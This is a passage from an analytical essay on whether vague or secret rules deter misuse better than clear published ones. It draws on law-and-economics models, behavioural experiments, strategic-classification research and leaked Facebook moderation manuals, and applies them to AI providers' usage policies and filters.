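The likelihood of compliance, shown in the table's third column, falls steadily as the rule gets vaguer, even where effort rises. A developer facing a spread of 20 takes nearly 50% more precautions than one who knows the line, yet is more likely to violate the rule. Raskolnikov finds the same general pattern, in which greater certainty usually makes people more likely to comply even when they put in less effort.

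He relies partly on a reanalysis of Calfee and Craswell's simulations. In one of them, people choose how much risk to take on a scale where 500 is best for society and higher numbers are more dangerous. When the law is almost perfectly clear, they choose 497, which is practically certain to be lawful. When it is very vague (a spread of 400), they choose 500, which has a 50% chance of being lawful. Judged by social benefit, the two laws work equally well despite this difference. People take the least risk, 407, at a moderate spread of 100, where their choice has an 82% chance of being lawful. At a spread of 1,000, they choose 626, which has a 45% chance.

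Many regulators believe that a vague rule makes people more careful, because people who don't know where the line is will be too frightened to take aggressive positions. Lawyers call this the *in terrorem* effect. Raskolnikov cites examples of the US tax authority and the Food and Drug Administration withholding guidance for this reason. He thinks these regulators are misled because they judge compliance by effort. When a line becomes clearer, people drop the precautions they had taken as insurance, which looks like a decline in compliance even though fewer of them are breaking the rule.

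Whether that answers the regulators depends on what they want. A provider that has set its threshold correctly should prefer the clear rule, because the extra 24 units of precaution cost more than they are worth. If it suspects the threshold is too low, it might want the extra precautions, but it could get them more reliably by announcing a higher threshold. The developer in the example would meet a published requirement of 74 units and still make $26,000, compared with an expected $14,500 under the vague rule.

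The finding rests on simulations, which Raskolnikov says are not a rigorous proof. He gets the same result with three other bell-like curves, but in nine of Calfee and Craswell's forty relevant scenarios, the pattern reverses at very high levels of uncertainty. He sets these cases aside as unrealistic because someone who made no effort to comply would still succeed at least 8% of the time. His basic model also assumes that the gatekeeper examines every case and that violators lose only the benefit they were after.

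Vagueness looks worse if the provider doesn't examine every scanner. If it examines each one with probability p, the developer keeps the benefit in the unexamined cases, and the expected gain becomes (1 − p)b + pbF(x) − C(x). With the figures above, precautions are worth taking only if the provider examines more than about 61% of scanners when the spread is 5, or about 84% when it is 20. A provider that can't inspect many scanners therefore has an extra reason to make its rule clear.

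A penalty can make up for missed violations. If the provider examines half of all scanners, it can restore the original incentive by taking away a violator's benefit and adding a fine of the same size. Raskolnikov warns against also raising the fine to offset the chance that the conduct turns out to be lawful. A developer who was 90% likely to be within the rules would then face a much larger fine than one who was 50% likely. No amount of care would make the scanner worth launching, so the vague limit would become an outright ban.

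### Who gains and who loses from uncertainty?

Baker and Raskolnikov study how uncertainty affects a regulated firm's profits, not how careful the firm is. They call uncertainty harmful or beneficial based on its effect on the firm, so uncertainty they call harmful could still be good for the public.

Their example is a livestock farm that faces stricter regulation if officials decide it is a "significant" polluter. The farm chooses what share of its waste to capture. Officials pursue serious shortfalls more often than minor ones. In the simplest version, the chance of enforcement rises by one percentage point for each point of shortfall. Suppose the farm captures 60% of its waste. If it knows the standard is 60%, it is safe. If the standard is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, the farm gets no reward for beating the lower figure but runs a 20% risk of enforcement under the higher one. Its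 overall risk rises from zero to 10%, although the average standard is still 60%. The same thing happens if officials pursue every violation but set larger fines for larger shortfalls. If neither the chance of enforcement nor the fine rises with the shortfall, vagueness could help or hurt the farm.

Uncertainty about inspections can be harmless because only the average inspection rate matters to the farm. A rate that is equally likely to be 10% or 50% is no worse for the farm than a steady 30%.

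The beneficial kind arises when a firm needs permission to act and the regulator is cautious, readily approving only proposals that clearly exceed what it thinks the law requires. Suppose the chance of approval rises by one percentage point for each unit by which the scanner's precautions exceed the provider's requirement. A developer offering 60 units has a 10% chance if the requirement is 50. If the requirement is equally likely to be 30 or 70, the chance is either 30% or zero, which averages 15%. The developer gains because a strict reading of the policy lowers its chance by only 10 points, to zero, while a lenient reading raises it by 20.

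That gain depends on the regulator's caution. If the regulator is equally willing to approve every proposal that meets its reading of the law, applicants could end up better or worse off. The result doesn't show that applicants take more care, but it does suggest that, where developers can ask for permission, the same vague policy can help those who ask and hurt those who launch first and wait for enforcement.

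### The best case for vagueness

In two more recent models, vagueness is more useful because it substitutes for information that the gatekeeper lacks. In Lang (2016), *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, the gatekeeper does not know how much each firm stands to gain. His example is a European Union rule that exempts certain agreements between firms from competition law if their market shares are below 30%. Estimates of market share are imprecise because people disagree about what counts as the market, so firms near the limit cannot be sure whether officials will place them above or below it.

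Suppose the penalty is 100 and official estimates can be off by up to ten percentage points in either direction, with all errors equally likely. A firm with a 25% share then has a one-in-four chance of a penalty, so it goes ahead only if it expects to gain more than 25. A firm with a 35% share has a three-in-four chance, so it goes ahead only if it expects to gain more than 75. With perfect measurement, the smaller firm would go ahead for any gain, and the larger one would need to gain more than 100. Uncertainty therefore discourages low-value agreements just below the line and permits some high-value ones just above it. In Lang's numerical examples, the best amount of uncertainty increases total welfare by 30% to 305%, depending on the distribution of harms and the weight he gives to firms' profits.

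The result assumes that firms know their own gains, that harm rises faster than gains as market share grows, and that the regulator has already put the line in the best place. It also assumes that the penalty does not vary with the harm each firm actually causes, and that the uncertainty is fairly small. Lang notes that uncertainty may make officials less accountable and lead firms to waste money on producing evidence. The uncertainty he studies is a by-product of legal norms, and he writes that he does "not recommend designing especially ambiguous norms".

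For AI misuse, the most doubtful assumption is that a large private gain is a good reason to let someone proceed. A company that expects to earn a lot from a security scanner probably has customers who value it. But a thief may also expect to earn a lot from stolen passwords, and screening people by expected gain would let the thief through while discouraging a hobbyist. Lang's mechanism therefore makes more sense for disputes among legitimate businesses than for keeping out criminals.

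*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) starts from the fact that taking care costs some people less than others. Negligence law ignores most of these differences. It holds everyone to the care that would be reasonable for an average person, and those who fall short pay for the accidents they cause. In the paper's numerical example, a level of care x leaves expected accident costs of 1/x, and the law requires a level of 1. Someone whose care costs a quarter of the average should ideally choose a level of 2, but has no reason to go above 1. Someone whose care costs three times the average should ideally choose about 0.58, but goes up to 1 to avoid liability. Only people whose care costs more than four times the average ignore the requirement and choose the level that suits them.

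Uncertainty reduces this bunching in two ways, one of which is called smoothing. If nobody knows exactly where liability stops, extra care keeps lowering the risk of paying damages even beyond the expected line, so people who can take care cheaply do more of it, while those who find it expensive stop earlier.

The other is projection, in which people guess the standard from their own circumstances. A developer who can easily verify website owners may assume that most developers can, and conclude that the provider expects thorough checks. One who finds verification difficult will expect a laxer requirement. Both are partly wrong about the rule, but because of their mistakes, each moves closer to the level of care that makes sense for them.

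Smoothing works only if a known line would create a sudden change in incentives, as negligence law does. In the model it also helps that a careless party pays the full cost of an accident, which is a much better calibrated penalty than a refusal of service. Projection requires that the rule is set for a typical case, and that people know their own situation but not the average one and draw sensible statistical inferences. It can go badly wrong. For example, if a law penalises "abnormally dangerous" activities, people who do dangerous things all day may think those things are normal. People may also persuade themselves that whatever benefits them is lawful. Experience may eventually teach people what the rule requires, and developers who compare notes online would probably learn faster than drivers do.

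The two models differ on how much vagueness is useful. In Lang's model, even a small amount helps. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's example with smoothing alone, a small amount raises the total cost of accidents and precautions because people take extra precautions as a safety margin. A moderate amount brings the total down almost to the ideal, and a large amount raises it again. The results probably differ because Lang's firms make a yes-or-no choice, while the people in the other model can keep adding care. To use either result, a gatekeeper would need to know how uncertain people are about its rule and adjust the wording until they were uncertain to the right degree. Diver's method of asking people to judge hypothetical cases could measure the uncertainty, but it is hard to see how anyone would fine-tune it.

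A gatekeeper may also be able to get the missing information directly. An AI provider can ask developers who their customers are and what checks they can afford, then publish different requirements for different groups. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue for simple, vague standards because this kind of tailoring takes a lot of work, both for the state to design and for people to learn. Their argument applies more strongly to a court dealing with every driver in the country than to a company that already has an account record for each customer.

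### What people do in experiments

All these models assume that people calculate their average payoff. Experiments can test whether they do, and whether doubt about the law affects them the same way as doubt about getting caught.

*Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (Feldman and Teichman, 2009) tested how unclear law affects willingness to comply among several hundred students in Israel and the United States. Each student read one version of a hypothetical scenario and answered questions about whether to comply. The expected penalty was the same in every version, but in some the uncertainty came from imprecise law, and in others from imperfect enforcement of a clear law. Students were less willing to comply when the law was unclear than when its enforcement was uncertain.

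This is the most direct evidence against treating a vague rule as a deterrent. A model that multiplies the chance of detection by the chance of liability predicts no difference between the versions. One plausible explanation is that people can do what they want under an unclear law and still think of themselves as law-abiding, which they can't do if they break a clear law and hope to escape notice. The observed difference also suggests that a provider loses some deterrence when it replaces "this is forbidden, and we may be watching" with "this may be forbidden".

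Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, found that some kinds of uncertainty do deter. (This is not the Baker who worked with Raskolnikov.) Participants received real money and decided whether to take an action that would earn them more but might lead to a fine. In one condition the chance of being caught was 30%. In another it was equally likely to be 20% or 40%. In a third it was 20% or 40%, but participants weren't told which was more likely. The researchers varied the size of the fine in the same three ways, keeping the expected penalty constant. In general, the greater the uncertainty, the less often participants took the action.

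The result surprised at least one of the researchers, who had predicted the opposite. Previous studies had found that people prefer to gamble when they face a loss. For example, most would rather take a 25% chance of losing $20 than lose $5 for certain, which suggests that offenders should prefer an uncertain fine to a fixed one. Baker and colleagues describe their experiment as preliminary and their conclusions as tentative.

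Their work draws on evidence that people dislike unknown odds. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds thirty yellow balls and sixty that are blue or red in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on yellow than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or red" than on "yellow or red". No single belief about the number of blue balls can justify both choices, but in each case people pick the bet whose odds they know.

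Supporters of deliberate ambiguity can argue from this that a vague rule will frighten people more than the average risk warrants. If the developer dislikes unknown odds, the vague phrase "harmful hacking" may be a stronger deterrent than a published 30% chance of refusal. But Baker and colleagues tested unknown fines and unknown detection under a rule that everybody understood. Feldman and Teichman found that doubt about the law worked less well than doubt about enforcement. Together, the experiments support using a clear rule with unpredictable inspections rather than a vague rule.

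Even the argument for unpredictable inspections depends on whom the gatekeeper is trying to deter. The theoretical analysis in *Ambiguity and enforcement* (Calford and DeAngelo, 2022) implies that police who want to reduce crime should conceal how they allocate resources if offenders dislike uncertainty, and reveal it if offenders like uncertainty. People who enjoy probing an AI system for weaknesses may well like uncertainty.

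A further experiment suggests that uncertainty can make people pay less attention to the law. In *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, Feldman and Lifshitz (2011) surveyed a representative panel of Israelis rather than students. They asked about employment practices under legal regimes that differed in how certain people could be of avoiding an employer's legal duties. When avoiding those duties was uncertain, the prospect had less influence on what participants said they would do, though they still expected it to influence other people. Uncertainty affected people with weak or moderate preferences more than those with strong ones.

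Feldman and Lifshitz see this as a possible advantage, since it may stop people from arranging their affairs just to get a legal benefit. It is less encouraging for a gatekeeper who wants to restrain determined people. The study concerned a benefit rather than a penalty, but if the pattern also holds for penalties, a vague ban would mostly affect people who did not much care about the forbidden activity.

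### Can students stand in for companies?

Unlike a student reading a scenario, a company may have a lawyer, a compliance budget and someone to ask for clarification, and it can put the same question to the gatekeeper several times a year. Economists usually assume that large companies are risk-neutral because their shareholders can spread their money across many firms. If so, we can learn little about these companies from people's general dislike of unknown odds, and the models of Calfee and Craswell or Raskolnikov are a better guide. But Baker and Raskolnikov point out that companies can behave cautiously for other reasons. Managers may act on their own preferences, and a firm that is short of cash or close to bankruptcy has to consider more than the average outcome.

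Some evidence from business practice fits the models. Raskolnikov reports that when an American public company plans a reorganisation with uncertain tax treatment, it usually asks its law firm for a written opinion. Shareholders typically expect a "should" opinion, meaning a 65–85% chance that the tax treatment will survive review, or a "will" opinion, meaning 85–95%. Companies rarely proceed if their lawyers can say only that success is more likely than not. They leave themselves a safety margin, as the developer did when the rule was moderately vague. However, the tax authority is certain to examine these deals, and lawyers may read a vague rule more leniently over time.

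Vague law can also end a deal. In 2016 a Delaware court allowed Energy Transfer to withdraw from a $33 billion merger with the Williams Companies because its law firm, Latham & Watkins, would not give a "should" opinion on the tax treatment. Another elite firm thought the opinion would have been justified. The two companies could not get a reliable answer even with some of the best legal advice available.

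The experiments are therefore most informative about individual AI users and small developers, who often decide alone and without advice. They are much less informative about how a frontier AI company would respond to a safety law, because its decisions pass through lawyers, executives and a board, and it can negotiate with the regulator before it acts. Feldman and Teichman's result should also carry less weight than a study of real decisions, because people can easily say they would comply when nothing is at stake. Baker and colleagues used real money, but a laboratory fine is still very different from losing access to the model on which a business depends.

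## When does hiding the test stop people from gaming it?

In the economic models of vague rules, a railway tries to avoid liability by running fewer trains, which start fewer fires. AI providers also have to worry about people who put their effort into looking safe instead of reducing harm. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as "strategic classification". They assume that a gatekeeper sorts people with a test, and that people can change the traits it measures if they are willing to spend the effort or money.

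### Setting a test that people will prepare for

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that wants to admit promising pupils. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well, so the school could use the number of books at home to choose among applicants. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the test can buy many that nobody reads.

In their model, the gatekeeper first publishes a test. Each applicant then decides whether to change anything before taking it. An applicant with true features x presents whichever features y give the highest value of

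V × pass(y) − cost(x, y)

where V is what passing is worth, pass(y) is 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails, and cost(x, y) is the cost of changing from x to y. Someone who already passes changes nothing. Someone who would fail looks for the cheapest change that would be enough, and makes it only if it costs less than passing is worth. The gatekeeper wants its decisions to match the applicants' original features.

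Suppose an AI provider offers looser limits to security professionals and scores each application out of 100 for trustworthiness. Only applicants whose true quality is 60 or more should pass. An applicant gains 10 from passing and loses 1 for each point they add to their score, for example by padding a CV. Applicants who would just break even still add the points.

Applicants can raise their scores by at most ten points through gaming. With a public pass mark of 60, everyone whose true score is at least 50 can therefore pass. With a public mark of 70, only those whose true score is at least 60 can pass, so the provider admits exactly the right people even though it has published its test in full.

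Suppose the provider keeps the mark at 70 but hides it. An applicant at 62 guesses that the mark is 66, buys four points and fails, although she deserves to pass. If she had known the mark, she would have bought eight points and had a net gain of 2. The table shows what happens if everyone makes the same guess.

| True quality | Public mark of 60 | Public mark of 70 | Hidden mark of 70, guessed as 66 |
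|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Pays 5, passes wrongly | Fails | Fails |
| 58 | Pays 2, passes wrongly | Fails | Pays 8, fails |
| 62 | Passes free | Pays 8, passes | Pays 4, fails wrongly |
| 68 | Passes free | Pays 2, passes | Fails wrongly |
| 75 | Passes free | Passes free | Passes free |

Hiding the pass mark of 70 can only turn away people who deserve to pass, because no applicant below 60 would pay enough to reach 70, whatever they guessed. Hiding a pass mark of 60 keeps out some applicants in the fifties, who guess the mark too low and fail, while everyone who deserves to pass still does. In this example, secrecy helps a test that makes no allowance for gaming and harms one that does.

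The raised mark also burdens honest applicants. An applicant at 65 is already qualified but must spend 5 to prove it, and one at 60 must spend as much as access is worth. If the qualified applicants are spread evenly between 60 and 100, a quarter of them have to spend something, and the average over all of them is 1.25. Researchers call this average the "social burden" of a test.

A hidden mark of 60 that nobody tried to guess would be better than either public mark, since it would admit the right people at no cost to them. But Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information about a test may leak and outsiders can often work out a test from its results. They accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, and they prove that for some patterns of cost, even finding a nearly optimal public test is computationally intractable unless P = NP.

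The example also assumes that points cost everyone the same. If professional fraudsters can buy points at half price, a public pass mark of 70 admits any of them who score at least 50 before buying any points. A pass mark of 80 would keep out the unqualified fraudsters, but it would also exclude every honest applicant who starts below 70.

### The price of opacity

Applicants who can't see a test will try to infer it. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit records to reverse-engineer the secret scoring formula of SCHUFA, a credit agency. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models applicants who learn about a hidden test from examples, such as which of their friends got a loan.

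They define the "price of opacity" as the gatekeeper's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the test, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one. A positive price means hiding the test makes decisions less accurate. Suppose the security applicants are spread evenly from 40 to 100. With a public mark of 70, the gatekeeper makes no mistakes. If the mark is hidden and everyone guesses 66, the gatekeeper wrongly rejects everyone from 60 up to 70, or about one applicant in six. The price of opacity is then about 17 percentage points.

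Ghalme and colleagues also prove that a hidden test makes more errors than a published one if secrecy changes the outcome for a large enough share of people. That share must be more than twice the published test's error rate.

Hiding a test makes it less accurate if doing so changes more than twice as many results as the published test gets wrong. Suppose a published test gets 5% of cases wrong and hiding it changes the result in 12% of cases. At most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections, because the published test had only 5 points of error. The other 7 or more must be new mistakes, so the hidden test gets at least 7% of cases wrong. Secrecy can also do harm when it changes fewer results.

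In a simulation with a single score, each applicant estimated the test from a sample of other people's results. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points with very small samples. It fell to about 30 points with around 100 examples and then stopped falling, even though applicants' estimates were already close to correct with about 30 examples. Small mistakes matter because applicants raise their scores only as far as they think they need to. Their scores therefore cluster around their estimate of the pass mark, and a slightly low estimate makes them fail.

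A second experiment used 20,222 loan records from the lending website Prosper. The researchers simulated how borrowers would change six features, including their credit card use and the amount they asked for. Hiding the test raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when borrowers saw few examples and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified borrowers who would have passed a published test failed the hidden one.

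Prosper also recorded who knew whom, so the researchers could trace individual cases. One borrower would have qualified on her true features, but lenders had refused most of her contacts. She drew the wrong conclusion from those refusals, changed her application and lost the loan. Secrecy therefore favours people whose contacts' results help them work out the rule. An AI company's large customers can compare many decisions and perhaps ask an account manager, while a lone developer may have seen only one refusal.

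These results concern a gatekeeper that designs its test for people who know it, then hides it. The price of opacity can be negative, as with the hidden mark of 60, and Ghalme and colleagues also found such cases. A gatekeeper could also adjust its test to everyone's guesses if it could predict them. But hiding the test makes the guesses harder to predict, because the gatekeeper no longer knows what people are responding to.

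### Hiding a test that keeps changing

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find that keeping a classifier secret can increase the gatekeeper's mistakes when the classifier is updated regularly, say every few weeks, even though users would always be studying an old version.

In their model, people arrive one at a time, and the gatekeeper revises its test as it learns from its errors. If the gatekeeper hides the current test, people respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, which they are assumed to know. Each older test counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, people respond almost entirely to the most recent of these earlier tests, and when it is near 1, they give them all similar weight.

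With a published test, the best deterministic method makes at most on the order of k_out × d mistakes. Here k_out is the largest number of profiles that one person can choose to present, and d measures the complexity of the set of tests under consideration. With a hidden test, the bound that Shao and colleagues prove for their method is larger by a factor of about

k_in / (1 − γ)

apart from a logarithmic term, where k_in is the largest number of different true profiles that can be made to look the same. If γ is 0.9, for example, 1/(1 − γ) is 10. They also prove that no deterministic method can always avoid this growth. Some cases force the 1/(1 − γ) factor on the gatekeeper, unless it has only a short list of candidate tests, and others force the k_in factor.

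The 1/(1 − γ) factor comes from people's out-of-date beliefs about the test. In one construction, a gatekeeper that publishes its test makes one mistake, learns the right test from it and makes no more. A gatekeeper that hides its test learns the same thing, but it keeps misjudging people because they go on preparing for the old test for about 1/(1 − γ) rounds.

The k_in factor arises because the gatekeeper loses information when the test is hidden. When people know the test, those who can't pass have no reason to change their features, so a rejected applicant's features are genuine. If the gatekeeper wrongly rejects someone, it can see what kind of applicant that person is. People who can't see the test may change their features in the hope of passing. Different kinds of applicant can then look identical, and the gatekeeper can't tell which kind it has wrongly rejected.

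Something similar could happen to a provider that tightens a hidden filter and later loosens it. Security researchers who had learned to avoid the word "exploit" would keep avoiding it after the change, and their odd phrasing would make the logs less useful for training the next filter.

The bounds describe the worst case, in which an adversary picks the order of arrivals, so a typical gatekeeper might do much better. They also assume that some available test could classify everyone correctly and that the gatekeeper doesn't randomise. The result is best read as a warning that frequent updates don't fix the problems with a secret test, since every update also leaves honest users with outdated advice.

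### Publishing several possible tests

A gatekeeper can also publish a set of possible tests without saying which one it will use. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a firm that announces a job interview on either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms. Candidates who know only one topic have to study the other or risk failing. In the model, people are extremely cautious and change their features only if they would then pass every test in the set.

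Hiding only the pass mark does little under these assumptions. Suppose the provider tells security applicants that the mark is between 60 and 70, when it is 60. Cautious applicants aim for 70, so those who score in the sixties work to reach it and those in the fifties don't try. The provider admits the same people as with a public mark of 70, and they put in the same effort. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove more generally that a range of marks has the same effect as making changes harder. It can discourage gaming, but it can't raise the highest accuracy that the test could reach without gaming.

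Leaving people unsure about what a test measures can make it more accurate. One simulation used data that no single straight line could sort correctly. The best published test was 88.4% accurate, compared with 94.5% when there were two possible tests and 99.2% when there were three. Applicants who wanted to improve had to satisfy all the possible tests, and this separated the qualified from the unqualified better than any one test did.

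The gatekeeper has to design the test and the uncertainty together. When the researchers trained a test for full disclosure on US employment data and made it ambiguous afterwards, its accuracy soon fell to 50%. Tests trained with the ambiguity in mind became more accurate as the researchers allowed more of it, until further ambiguity no longer helped. In another simulation, the burden on qualified people fell at first as the number of possible tests grew, then rose moderately.

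Hiding the test works only if people refuse to gamble. In the pass-mark example, an applicant at 55 who bets on a mark of 60 adds 5 points and gets in. Someone probing an AI filter can usually try again with almost no penalty, so they have little reason to wait for guaranteed success. Hiding the test makes more sense for developers who have to build their safeguards before a single review.

### When an unseen exam works

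The strongest theoretical case for opacity comes from research on pay. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to hide which parts of the syllabus a civil service exam would cover so that candidates would study all of it. Their modern examples of gaming include American law schools, which have improved their *U.S. News* rankings by cutting full-time student numbers to raise median test scores and by creating make-work jobs for their graduates.

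In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to divide effort between two tasks. There are two types of worker, who differ in which task they find easier, and the employer doesn't know which type it has. If the employer publishes a pay formula that rewards both tasks equally, the worker does only the easier one. Ederer and colleagues prove that letting the worker choose from a menu of simple published formulas can't get both types to put effort into both tasks either.

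The alternative is to write two formulas, one favouring each task, and toss a coin to choose between them after the worker has finished. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both tasks, because either formula might be chosen.

Invented figures can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose an AI provider wants developers to check their customers' identities and monitor what those customers do, and a developer finds one job 20% more costly than the other. If the provider publishes a reward of 1 per unit of effort on each, the developer puts 1 unit into the cheaper job and nothing into the costlier one. Suppose the provider instead secretly tosses a coin to decide which job earns 2 per unit and which earns nothing. The average reward is the same, but a moderately cautious developer (with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 in the model) puts about 0.46 units into the cheaper job and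 0.37 into the costlier one. Total effort falls by a sixth, which the provider may accept if either safeguard is useless without the other.

The coin toss exposes the developer to extra risk, and the provider has to compensate for it. Ederer and colleagues show that a published scheme does better under any of these conditions:

- The gatekeeper knows which task the other party finds easier, and can simply pay more for the harder one.
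- The other party finds both tasks equally easy, so a published formula already works (and chance errors in measuring the two tasks are not perfectly correlated).
- The other party doesn't dislike risk enough to spread its effort.
- The gatekeeper's need for balance is weaker than the other party's preference for one task.

They prove that the coin toss wins in three limiting cases: when the worker only slightly prefers one task, when the worker is very averse to risk and the employer measures performance accurately, and when measurement errors are either small or closely correlated across the two tasks. The comparison covers only pay formulas in which each unit of measured performance earns a fixed amount. In principle, a more complicated published contract could do better than the coin toss, though people might struggle to understand it.

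The employer hides very little here, since the worker knows both tasks, both formulas and the odds. Similarly, a regulator could publish a full list of the dangerous capabilities that companies must test for and choose at random which results to check. The companies would know exactly what the regulator wanted. Hiding of this kind is much closer to making unpredictable inspections under a clear rule than to using a vague phrase such as "harmful hacking".

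The argument also applies only when the gatekeeper wants people to do all the things that might be tested. This is true of developers, whose safeguards improve when they prepare for every possible check, but not of attackers, who get better at attacking when they prepare for every possible filter.

### What makes a test gameable

Cofone and Strandburg, who think gatekeepers overstate the threat of gaming, say it requires a proxy that is only loosely connected to what the gatekeeper cares about. People must also be able to change the proxy without giving up more than they gain, and know enough about how the test combines its inputs to change the right ones.

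Some features can't be changed. If an employer's software prefers tall applicants for a job stacking shelves, a short applicant who finds out can't use that knowledge to score better, but can object that height isn't an advantage on the lower shelves. Other features can be changed, but doing so has drawbacks. Suppose airport software flags passengers who pay cash for a last-minute ticket. A drug courier could avoid the flag by booking two weeks ahead with a credit card, but this would make smuggling harder, because cash leaves fewer traces and a late booking may suit the smugglers' supply chain.

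A proxy works best when it is much easier to satisfy for people who have the quality it is meant to detect. In the pass-mark example, adding a point took every applicant the same effort, which is why honest applicants had to do so much. If a genuine security professional could add points with only 0.1 units of effort each by asking an employer for a reference, an applicant at 60 would need only 1 unit to reach the public mark of 70. The provider could then publish its test with much less harm to honest applicants.

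Some responses to disclosure are good for everyone. People may correct a filter's mistakes, as the developer did by rewording a blocked request, or they may improve their conduct, as a prisoner might after learning that good behaviour counts towards parole.

Whether a change counts as gaming or improvement can depend on how long it lasts. Cofone and Strandburg describe an employer who announces that she will soon promote someone hardworking. An employee who works hard for the next few weeks has shown that he can do it, but he may stop once he has the promotion. A developer could likewise check who owns each website while the provider is reviewing the scanner, then stop a month later. Publishing the requirement does no harm in that case, provided someone reviews the scanner again after approval.

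Gatekeepers can also use the threat of gaming to serve themselves. A company with a gameable test can hide it or pay for a better one, and Cofone and Strandburg point out that the company's interests match society's only imperfectly. Hiding the test may be cheaper for the company even when it is worse for society overall, because the people wrongly rejected bear much of the harm. Secrecy also makes those mistakes harder for outsiders to find. When Consumers Union, an American consumer group, sought the models that several large insurers used to score customers, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality served the public interest.

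Part of Cofone and Strandburg's case applies poorly to AI filters. They argue that people can rarely falsify the data an algorithm uses, because someone else usually collects it. They also argue that models with many inputs are hard to game, because a person would have to change several things at once. Both points make sense for credit scores and parole decisions. But someone who uses an AI model writes the input, can reword it in seconds, and can have software try thousands of versions. A filter that displayed a numerical score would make this search even easier. The fear of gaming is therefore more reasonable for filters that judge wording alone than for most of the systems Cofone and Strandburg discuss.

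### Can the feature change while the harm stays the same?

A gatekeeper can apply these findings by asking, for each feature it measures, whether someone could change that feature without changing the harm. For the security scanner, the answer varies by feature.

| What the provider measures | Could a bad actor change it and do the same harm? | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the scanner only reports flaws and never copies data | No, because a scanner that meets the condition can't steal the data | Publish the requirement |
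| Whether each customer has placed a code supplied by the provider on the website to be scanned | Only by first gaining control of the site | Publish the requirement |
| Whether the developer has a long account history | Yes, by waiting or buying an old account | Publish it, but give it little weight |
| Whether the customer has ticked a box to confirm ownership | Yes, at no cost | Replace it with a real check |
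| Whether a request contains words such as "exploit" | Yes, by rewording | Keep the word list private and don't rely on it for long |

Secrecy about the first two features would mainly stop honest developers from doing what the provider wants. The ticked box is a poor proxy whether or not the provider explains it, because anyone who sees it can guess its purpose.

The word list is the difficult case, because some features are informative only while nobody knows that the gatekeeper is watching them. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, the police may learn a lot about who is dealing drugs by watching a gang's meeting place, until the gang finds out and meets elsewhere. Hiding such a feature can work for a while, and the provider can still publish the rule itself.

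## What happened when platforms' secret moderation rules leaked?

For most of the 2010s, Facebook published short Community Standards for its users and gave its moderators much longer, secret manuals. Workers repeatedly leaked those manuals to journalists. Each leak was a rough natural test of whether secrecy stopped people from gaming the rules. If it did, gaming should have increased once anyone could read the manuals.

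### Three leaks in five years

In February 2012 the website Gawker published a 17-page manual obtained from a worker at oDesk, a freelancing site whose workers moderated posts for Facebook. Social Media Collective's *The dirty job of keeping Facebook clean* (2012) describes the manual as the way Facebook put its public standards into practice. The manual was much more specific than those standards, which at the time were very general, with statements such as "we don't allow bullying". The digital rights group EFF noted that the manual banned photos showing female nipples but allowed crushed heads and limbs "so long as no insides are showing". It also banned photos of drunk or sleeping people with drawings on their faces, presumably as a form of bullying.

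In 2016, the German SZ-magazine obtained a much larger set of rules. *Stuck in the web of evil* contrasts public statements, such as one refusing to tolerate "behaviour that puts people in danger", with hundreds of hidden rules about particular cases. Moderators had to delete a video of someone being tortured only if the person posting it added a comment such as "I enjoy watching how much pain he's suffering from". Fox News reported that users could write "migrants are dirty" but not "migrants are dirt".

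The migrant rule shows why Facebook had reason to fear disclosure, since anyone who knew the rule could add one letter and keep the insult. But the rules were also hard to guess for people who meant no harm. One new moderator in Berlin deleted a bloody picture of a corpse, then learned from a supervisor that it was allowed. If trained staff couldn't predict the rules, users reading the public version were unlikely to.

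The largest leak of the three came in May 2017, when the Guardian published the "Facebook Files". According to VICE News, the newspaper had reviewed more than 100 training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. Suzor, in *After the ‘Facebook Files’, the social media giant must be more transparent*, contrasts the detail in these documents with the "vague community standards" that users could read. Moderators were to delete "someone shoot Trump" but could leave up a sentence explaining how to break a woman's neck. Morris (2017), in *Facebook’s Content Screening Guidelines Leaked*, quotes the training materials' reasoning that people often call for violence in "facetious and unserious ways" and that moderators should concentrate on preventing real harm.

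Two legal scholars, Margot Kaminski and Kate Klonick, explain the exception for Trump in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Facebook, Free Expression and the Power of a Leak* (2017). Facebook classed heads of state as "vulnerable", so it treated even generic calls for violence against them as credible threats. American law, by contrast, gives speech about public figures more protection than speech about private people.

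Kaminski and Klonick also describe how campaigners used the leaked "revenge porn" policy to press Facebook for a broader rule. A private Facebook group called Marines United had circulated nude photos of female Marines, and in April 2017 Facebook announced that it would do more to remove such pictures. But the leaked policy did not cover most of the photos in that group. Campaigners could hardly have found this loophole and pressed Facebook to close it while the policy was secret.

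### Facebook's defence, and its change of mind

Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's content policy, responded to the Files within days. She said the company did not publish all its moderation methods because it wanted to discourage "workarounds" (Segarra, 2017, *‘We Get Things Wrong.’ Facebook’s Head of Global Policy Responds*). A former employee of Facebook's Berlin contractor had given SZ-magazine the same explanation. The magazine compared it to a state sealing its law books to keep people from breaking the law more skilfully.

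Bickert also called the leaked rules a "snapshot in time", according to Talbot and Bourassa, because her colleagues met every two weeks to discuss changes. This slightly weakens the argument for secrecy, because the more often the rules change, the sooner a leaked copy becomes useless to someone looking for loopholes. Still, most rules presumably survived any given meeting.

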